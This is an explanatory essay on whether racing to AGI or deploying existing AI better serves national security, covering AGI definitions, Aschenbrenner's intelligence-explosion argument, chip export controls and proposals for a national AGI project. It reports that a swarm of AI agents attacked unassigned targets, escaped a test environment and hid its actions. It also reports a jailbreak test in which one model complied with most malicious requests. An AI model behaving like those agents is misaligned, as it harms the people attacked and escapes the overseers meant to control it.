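# Racing to AGI or deploying existing AI: which better serves national security

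## What the choice is and how the debate began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some officials, company heads and scholars, most of them American, believe the first country to build it would gain a large and perhaps permanent lead over its rivals. They think a government that cares about its security should therefore try to build it first. Others think a country does more for its security by using the AI it already has in its armed forces, agencies and firms. Both courses require money, chips and skilled people, and governments are short of all of them.

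Governments themselves rarely build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. A state therefore mostly chooses whether its policies will favour the race to AGI or the deployment of existing AI. It can speed up permits for data centres, restrict the sale of chips to rivals, pay for research, buy AI for its own forces, train staff and write rules for what firms may release. Some of these steps serve both aims, but others serve only one. A crash programme to train an AGI does little this year for a logistics unit that still lacks permission to use a commercial model, and new purchasing rules for that unit do not bring AGI closer.

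The United States is doing some of both. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act. Many push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. Another creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to make policy for advanced AI and AGI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

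### No agreed finish line

OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The International AI Safety Report, a survey by experts nominated by some thirty governments, describes it as a system that matches or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, point out that these are different goals. Economically valuable work arguably includes most physical labour, so OpenAI's definition seems to require capable robots as well as software, while the Safety Report's seems to cover only cognitive work.

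Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace such phrases with a measurement. They say an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score models from 0 to 100 per cent using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Because the test demands breadth, a model can outdo any professor in one subject and still fail. The systems of 2025 did fail, and poor long-term memory was a prominent reason, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this standard, arguing that human abilities are themselves far from general.

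Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. In principle it is more advanced than AGI, but writers blur the two. The congressional commission that proposed a national AGI project in 2024 had in mind systems that would at least match people in every cognitive domain and beat the sharpest human minds at every task, according to MeriTalk, a news site on federal technology. Such systems would already count as superintelligence by most other definitions.

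Negele and colleagues list possible finish lines for the race to AGI in the order AI might reach them. At the first, AI does AI research better than most human experts. Later, it does all scientific work that isn't physical, from forming hypotheses to interpreting results. After that, it does all the cognitive work in the economy, including jobs that rely on unwritten know-how, and at the last it does all work, including physical work. Depending on which finish line they have in mind, some people say that AGI has arrived and others that it is decades away.

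How a government defines AGI affects what it should prepare for. If AGI means automated AI research, a government has reason to concentrate chips in a few laboratories and hurry, whereas automating all human work would require planning for robots, factories and many more years. Two ministers can read the same forecast of "AGI by 2030" and prepare for different events. A rival's announcement that it had reached AGI would reveal little about what its AI could do. An agreement to stop short of AGI, or a threat against anyone who came close, would need a threshold that inspectors could recognise.

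The essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor define AGI. It finds that most definitions describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. It also leaves the meaning of "race" open, and cites an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

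On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which has made official American usage harder to interpret. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, so it would cover a spam filter. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use, sometimes on the same web page. A federal document from late 2026 that promises to advance Super Intelligence may therefore be about ordinary software.

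### Deployment, diffusion and compute

Deployment, which soldiers call fielding, means putting an AI system into regular use in an armed force, an agency or a firm. The US government did this in September 2026 when it opened its America.gov portal, which uses two existing models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, to answer questions about public services.

Diffusion is the slower and larger process by which a technology spreads through an economy or a military until it changes how work is done. Besides buying the technology, organisations have to train people, put records into a form that software can read, and rearrange jobs. The usual comparison is electricity, which economists class as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves many sectors, usually over decades. Factories gained its full benefit only after their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. In Washington, "diffusion"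 also has a commercial sense. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes officials who use it to mean exporting American hardware, software and standards as widely as possible.

Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had about 15 per cent, according to Segal. Compute is one resource the two aims might compete for, since a chip that is training next year's model cannot at the same time run a current one for a hospital or an army staff.

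### What counts as national security

Most of the literature is about the security of the United States, with China as the rival. Security here includes deterring wars and winning those that come, but also economic strength, because a country that grows faster for long enough can outspend its rivals. Negele and colleagues imagine a world of AGI-makers and AGI-takers, in which the makers decide who gets access to their systems and on what terms. Security also includes protection from attack, including by small groups. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help in building biological weapons. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts this episode among the causes of that month's alarm.

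A state also wants to keep control of its own technology, and it could lose that control to a supplier or to the AI itself. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum required American departments to ensure that no company or other outsider could switch off, weaken or alter the AI their forces rely on without prior approval, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some months earlier, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had designated the company a supply-chain risk even as Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran. Loss of control to the AI itself means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes.

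The choice is different for countries outside the two leading powers. Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and Negele and colleagues fear that it will have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and becoming marginal in the world. Segal notes that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. A British or Indian reader may accept every argument for an American AGI project and still have no guidance on what their own country should do.

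### From China's plan to the calls for a slowdown

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A critical history in Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race from that document. The history's author argues that technology firms promoted the idea of a race in order to win contracts and lighter regulation. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, urged a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT came out the following month, and the administration began to give more weight to the prospect of AGI.

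Two publications brought the case for an AGI race to a wide audience in 2024. In June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that the free world's survival depended on reaching AGI first. On 19 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. The top one was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

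President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, took as proof of how close the competition was. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan lists nearly a hundred federal actions under three aims. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme gives these as faster innovation, domestic AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. In practice that meant removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for data centres, discouraging state AI laws, making government purchases faster (especially the Pentagon's), and getting other countries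 to adopt American technology.

Little of this requires believing that AGI is near, and several of the president's advisers did not believe it was. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. In the autumn of 2025, critics outside government also argued that a country absorbed in pursuing AGI could fall behind its rivals in using AI.

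Then in 2026 some of the people building the technology called for slower development. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own over many steps, had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to attack. The incident is named after Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each leading company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, with more time for checks. Martin reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed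 with him within a day.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government, the two that mattered most, backed a slowdown. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes the reply from China's foreign ministry, which complained of fearmongering. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. He still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful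 for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### What "existing AI" means in December 2026

The AI that governments could deploy today is far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Current models take a goal, plan the steps, write and run programs, search the web and work through long tasks, alone or in large groups. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that they write most of the code at the major AI companies, although four years earlier they could barely produce a coherent line. He saw similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law. The Hugging Face incident is evidence of ability as well as danger, since the agents organised themselves, broke out of a closed test environment and hid what they were doing. Abilities have also been uneven. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues cited models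 that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one that did hours of a junior programmer's work but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Models have improved a great deal since, but a ministry that buys one still has to check which tasks it can do reliably.

### The positions and what divides them

Those who want to reach AGI first think the advantage would be so large that a government should shape its policy on chips, energy and secrecy around that goal. Some of them would leave the work to private laboratories under government protection, and others want a national project. Advocates of deployment would focus on getting existing systems into use, because they think power comes from how armies and industries use a technology. Opponents of racing say that haste causes the dangers it is meant to prevent: accidents, loss of control, and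 a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Under another proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Some people combine positions from different camps; Amodei, for example, wants both a slower pace and an American lead.

Much of the disagreement is about facts and forecasts. One question is whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, or whether the others would catch up before it could use the lead. That depends partly on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that might begin once AI does most of the work of improving AI. The case for deployment depends on what deployed systems have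 achieved so far in war and in the economy. American policy rests on many assumptions about China, which may be racing to AGI or may be mainly concerned with spreading AI through its factories and public services. It also matters how near AGI is, and whether the money, chips and people used to pursue it would otherwise have gone into deployment.

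## The case for reaching AGI first

The argument for racing is a chain of forecasts with a moral judgement near the end. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it at greatest length in "Situational Awareness", his 165-page essay of June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay an eye-opening synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, and warned that it relied on a lot of speculation. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the forecast as well as a belief in it. Two years later Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made a more guarded version of the case with newer evidence. Put together, the argument runs:

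1. AI will soon be able to do the work of AI researchers.
2. AI will then improve much faster, in an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence.
3. The country that leads will turn this into weapons, cyber power and economic growth before its rivals can respond.
4. An authoritarian state, in practice China, could be that country, and must not be.
5. The democracies must therefore get there first, with enough of a lead to do it safely.

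### From automated research to an intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over AI research early because the whole job happens on a computer and doesn't require robots. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his "Situational Awareness", describes the job as reading papers, thinking of an idea, writing an experiment to test it, interpreting the result and starting again. He says some of the most important advances of the past decade were very simple, including one that amounted to fixing a bug. Extrapolating from the models of 2024, he thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. The amount of code that models now write at AI companies is some evidence for his view, though code is only part of the job.

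Aschenbrenner bases his case for an intelligence explosion on a series of estimates. Better methods let developers get the same performance from less compute, and he estimates that efficiency has historically improved by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. He then estimates that the chips in use by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. Allowing for copies that think faster than people, research effort would rise about a millionfold. He assumes that this would make progress only ten times as fast, which would still improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, within a year. He compares that gain with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a bright secondary-school pupil, but starting from systems already as good as expert researchers.

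Much depends on whether a millionfold increase in effort would produce a tenfold increase in speed. Aschenbrenner thinks the most serious obstacle is that experiments need chips, and the automated researchers would have no more of them than people do. He answers that they would use the chips more efficiently. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Partial automation is another obstacle. If AI did 70 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 3.3 times as fast. He expects the remaining tasks to delay the intelligence explosion by a couple of years. He also finds an objection from his friend James Bradbury especially compelling. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning,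 yet they contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. It therefore isn't obvious that adding artificial researchers would speed up progress so much.

Two later papers from the research group Forethought take the argument further. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines a version in which AI improves through better software on existing chips. Such an intelligence explosion could be especially fast because it would not require new factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. All of this is modelling and extrapolation from trends, since no one has yet seen a full intelligence explosion.

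An intelligence explosion would make small leads matter. When progress is steady, a country six months behind stays about six months behind, and can narrow the gap by copying the leader. But if the leader automates AI research and progress becomes ten times as fast, then by the time its rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old rate. The rival would then speed up too, so the leader would have a limited time to use its advantage.

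### From a lead to dominance

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead would bring military dominance is the Gulf War of 1991. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of "Situational Awareness", he writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with prepared defences and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, with advances such as guided munitions, early stealth and better tank sights. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's.

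He also claims that such a lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip across borders and disable nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might suffice, perhaps through hacking alone. Economic growth would widen the gap further, and he considers rates in the tens of per cent a year plausible. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would be almost fourteen times as large after a decade, while a rival growing at 3 per cent would be about a third larger.

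Amodei makes a similar comparison in his June essay. He imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, ten million of whom might work on weapons and ten million on military strategy. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic also cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and chains them into attacks. It gave selected partners access to the model in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to help fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. It also thinks the government that controls a model with a new military capability could field that capability in weeks.

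Mythos Preview is good evidence that a new model can suddenly change what is possible in one field, but new abilities can be put to use faster in software than in any other field. The claims about submarines and missile defence are much more speculative. Armed forces would have to build those systems in large numbers and test them against an enemy who hides, and Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress. The Gulf War comparison also has gaps, since the coalition won with weapons its forces had already bought and practised with, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon rejects the claim about nuclear deterrents outright.

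The argument still depends mostly on this step, the claim that AGI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* examines the case for racing premise by premise, and starts with whether any AI could give such an advantage. Suppose AI automates research and becomes superintelligent, but a rival can still deter attack and catch up a year or two later. The leader would then be richer and better armed, as the United States has often been, and a government could weigh the value of AGI against other uses of its money. If the lead instead let its holder disarm everyone else, almost no price would be too high, and even a modest chance of that would justify a great deal of spending. The evidence for this premise is weaker than for any other in the argument, and consists mostly of analogies and scenarios.

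### Why the leader should be a democracy

Dictators have always depended on people who might refuse to obey them. Aschenbrenner fears that a robot army and police force, programmed to obey one leader, would end the risk of coups and uprisings and so make a dictatorship permanent. He believes in free societies because he does not know which values are right, and such societies can find and correct their mistakes. He says his argument does not depend on American values being superior.

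Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. More capable AI would make this cheaper and more thorough. China also exports such technology to other autocrats. Anthropic adds that the Chinese armed forces have bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles.

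There is much better evidence of how the Chinese government treats its own citizens than of what it would do to other countries if it held an overwhelming lead. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know its intentions, but argues that the stakes are too high to risk finding out. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University for military readers, also calls for the "Free World" to win the AGI race, while averting the risks that superintelligence would pose to any winner.

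Machines that never disobey would be dangerous in a democracy too. Amodei worries that an automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders and let a government entrench itself. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and suggests that judges or a legal panel might be able to shut others down. On that view, reaching AGI first protects freedom only if the winning country's own institutions survive.

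### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race would encourage carelessness, and concludes that the democracies need a long lead. He regards controlling systems much more capable than people as an unsolved technical problem, and thinks solving it might require a six-month pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or a large share of a laboratory's chips. A country two years ahead could accept such a delay or diversion of chips, but one only two months ahead would press on for fear of losing its lead.

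He doubts that a treaty could do the same job. If a few months' lead would be decisive, each side would have an enormous amount to gain by cheating and would know that the other did too. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms cuts of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. His plan is to win first and then negotiate. Once China saw it could not catch up, the United States would offer to leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of dangerous weapons.

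The danger would come just before that offer. "Situational Awareness" acknowledges that a country about to fall permanently behind would have a strong incentive to attack its rival's data centres while it still could. The plan also requires someone with the authority to use the lead for safety work. American companies compete with one another, so even with a two-year lead over China, none of them would have much reason to stop for six months while the others continued. The common limits that Amodei has proposed for companies in democracies would be one way to address this problem.

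### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published a paper on 14 May 2026 that assumes AI capable of transforming the economy will arrive by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year.

In the better scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a model that can do something new and important, China doesn't have an equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to strengthen their computer networks and write the rules for AI. Most of the world runs on American systems, and Washington has the leverage to negotiate with Beijing about safety.

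In the worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, in both its economy and its armed forces, and gains more from it despite having slightly weaker models. Its hackers have gained deeper access to foreign infrastructure. Cheap Chinese data centres and models have spread through poorer countries and given Beijing influence there.

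Anthropic estimates that American models were at least several months ahead when it wrote, so its better scenario requires a considerably larger lead. It proposes three measures to get one:

- Stop the smuggling of chips, close off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment, and pay for enforcement.
- Punish and prevent "distillation attacks", in which a company uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them.
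- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to rely on Chinese systems.

Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic thinks a close race would be bad for safety, because companies would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test using a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

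Anthropic sells models in competition with Chinese companies, so it would benefit commercially from several of these measures. But its account is less favourable to an all-out race than Aschenbrenner's in that it objects to the word "race", which it says suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over how capable each side's models are, how widely its own economy and government use them, whose systems the rest of the world adopts, and whether its society stays stable through the change. Although Anthropic is a leading advocate of staying in front, it treats deployment as part of this contest. It ranks capability first, but says that a country with somewhat weaker models could still come out ahead by using them better.

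### How chips are supposed to secure the lead

Companies need compute to train and run models, and also to test ideas for new ones. Once AI systems do research, a company's supply of chips will also determine how many of them it can run. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in compute to compound, because more experiments lead to better methods and better models help design their successors.

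Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. The share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which counts by owner, gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. These estimates and Segal's figure of 15 per cent for May 2025 use different methods, but all show a very large American lead. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

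Aschenbrenner did not expect chips to hold China back for long. In 2024 he judged Huawei's chips only two or three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He thought electricity and construction would limit the largest data centres, and over the previous decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States had in total. He worried more about theft. He wrote that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their methods, or even a finished AGI, and start its own intelligence explosion. His first demand was to secure the laboratories, while Anthropic's is to tighten controls on chips. The growing American share of compute supports Anthropic's position on chips, but a lead in chips helps less if a rival can copy the AI developed with them.

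*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, which would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months. By the same estimate, copying through distillation cuts that lead by about half, to around six and a half months. If the estimate is right, ending distillation altogether would bring the United States only just inside the range of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, and well short of the two years that Aschenbrenner considers healthy.

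The lead also depends on Taiwan, which China claims. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although it has begun production in the United States. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips that the strategy relies on.

### Export controls in 2026

The United States loosened its chip export policy in January 2026 and tightened it in November. Until January, officials by default refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which still could not be sold to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI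 Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

Exporters could ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as they had shipped to customers in the United States. They had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples. Buyers had to screen their own customers to keep prohibited users from renting the chips remotely. The US government also took a 25 per cent cut.

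Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, objected that the rule could let about two million such chips into China. He compared this to all the compute a typical American frontier AI company owned, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. The rule is hard to reconcile with the belief that a few months' lead could decide the world's future. It fits better with David Sacks's idea of winning, which is a world that runs on American technology.

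By 11 May the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips the companies had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). China, which wants its companies to buy domestic chips, then kept out many of the approved chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, after a quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China.

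Two days later a new rule closed one of the loopholes that Anthropic had complained about. Chinese companies had been training models on American chips that they rented in other countries. This was legal because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold, given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), works out at about 570 of the most powerful chips that could be considered under the January rule. The new rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts serving Chinese customers.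 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except American-owned ones.

China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he saw no need for further limits on Nvidia's older chips.

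### Racing to shorten the uncertainty

Sarah Kreps also favours speed. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time comes before AGI arrives, a concern that has little to do with who wins. In this "pre-AGI zone", every government knows that its rivals are making progress, but none can tell how much. Missiles can be seen and counted, but advances in AI are hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. Governments that cannot see what a rival has tend to assume the worst, which worsens the security dilemma and can make an early attack look sensible. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. She compares this wait to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

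She also thinks AGI could make crises easier to manage. Governments might use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and how the other side would interpret them. If rivals ran compatible simulations, they might at least share some expectations about which moves would lead to war.

The argument works only if the race is fairly open. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can follow one another's progress through published test results and signs such as the size of data centres and the energy they use. She recognises that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The editors of the collection ask whether competition would make openness less likely, and Aschenbrenner's plan suggests that it might. Kreps would let companies keep their designs secret, so her argument need not conflict with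 better security at the laboratories. But it does require governments to reveal how advanced their best systems are, and a government that believed a few months could be decisive would want to conceal this.

Her historical parallel is also awkward. The crises she lists came after the United States had built the atomic bomb, and most came after the Soviet Union had too, so the bomb's arrival did not end the uncertainty.

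## Proposals for a national AGI project

People who want the United States to reach AGI first disagree about who should build it. Anthropic would leave the work to companies like itself, helped by tighter chip controls. In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a program closer to the Manhattan Project.

### What the commission recommended

All twelve commissioners, from both parties, approved the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which recommends that Congress set up and fund a national AGI project. The report defines AGI as a system that matches people in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, but these are different standards. A system that equalled a competent engineer, lawyer and biologist might meet the first and not the second, so the project's managers could not tell from the definition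 when they had finished.

The commission proposed two specific measures. One would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with funding to match. Congress usually votes money a year at a time, but companies have to order chips and electrical equipment long before they need them. The other measure would give a "DX rating" to whatever the project requires. DX is the higher of the two ratings the government can attach to an order under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones.

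Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that the DX rating could give the government priority access to every AI chip Nvidia sells and those already running in American data centres, as well as to AI models, training data and power transformers. It would not let the government seize property, but Ball thought it came close to command-and-control powers and could conceivably cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The commission gave no figure. Reuters reported that it stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies (Martina and Tong, 2024).

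The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's full report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), presents its evidence on AI in part of one chapter. Most of that evidence shows an American lead. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 per cent of the world's cloud computing market, while the three largest Chinese providers had about 8 per cent. Industry engineers estimated that Chinese generative models were at least a year behind, and the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba said two years.

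The chapter also shows how hard China was trying to catch up. One estimate put state-led investment in its semiconductor industry at more than $150 billion since 2014, before a new fund of $47.5 billion. The government planned to raise the country's computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. These figures are good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but they offer little evidence about AGI. The commission also remarks that military uses probably need only a fraction of the computing that the commercial market does, which seems at odds with a demand for top defence priority.

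### Who would own the project

The commission's two measures amount to public funding for private laboratories. They would help most with shortages of money and electricity, because a long contract helps a company borrow and a priority rating gets it equipment ahead of other buyers. They would do less to prevent theft, because each company would still guard its own models, although the government could write security requirements into its contracts.

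Funding alone would not guarantee the armed forces access to the resulting AGI either. In early 2026 a software developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would require it to give the Pentagon an AGI. According to SoylentNews, she said no and added that OpenAI controls which models it deploys.

In a consortium, the companies would keep their owners but pool their chips and researchers. Aschenbrenner expected such a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, with the core research team working at a secure site. One site is easier to guard than several, but it also gives spies and saboteurs a single target. Partners have less reason than competitors to skip safety work, but they would have to agree on a design. Ball asks who would choose between the leading companies' different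 technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could take part. When he wrote, the federal government was trying to break up Google and was investigating Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia for possible breaches of competition law, which would have conflicted with an effort to combine the companies.

The most drastic form is a merger under state control, with the government deciding who uses the AGI and whether to release it. That would settle the question of military access, but it would also make the government responsible for choosing research directions, keeping scarce staff and running a business with customers worldwide.

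Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Just before his remark, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, in its dispute with Anthropic. Fortune, as quoted by SoylentNews, said this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of Anthropic's production.

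Governments can also acquire influence piecemeal. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with shareholdings, subsidies, dependence on government orders and control over who gets compute, rather than with a seizure. He thinks it has begun by that measure. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and Washington already holds shares in the chipmaker Intel. Kalash favours small, non-voting stakes. These would give the public some of the profit but would not improve secrecy or military access.

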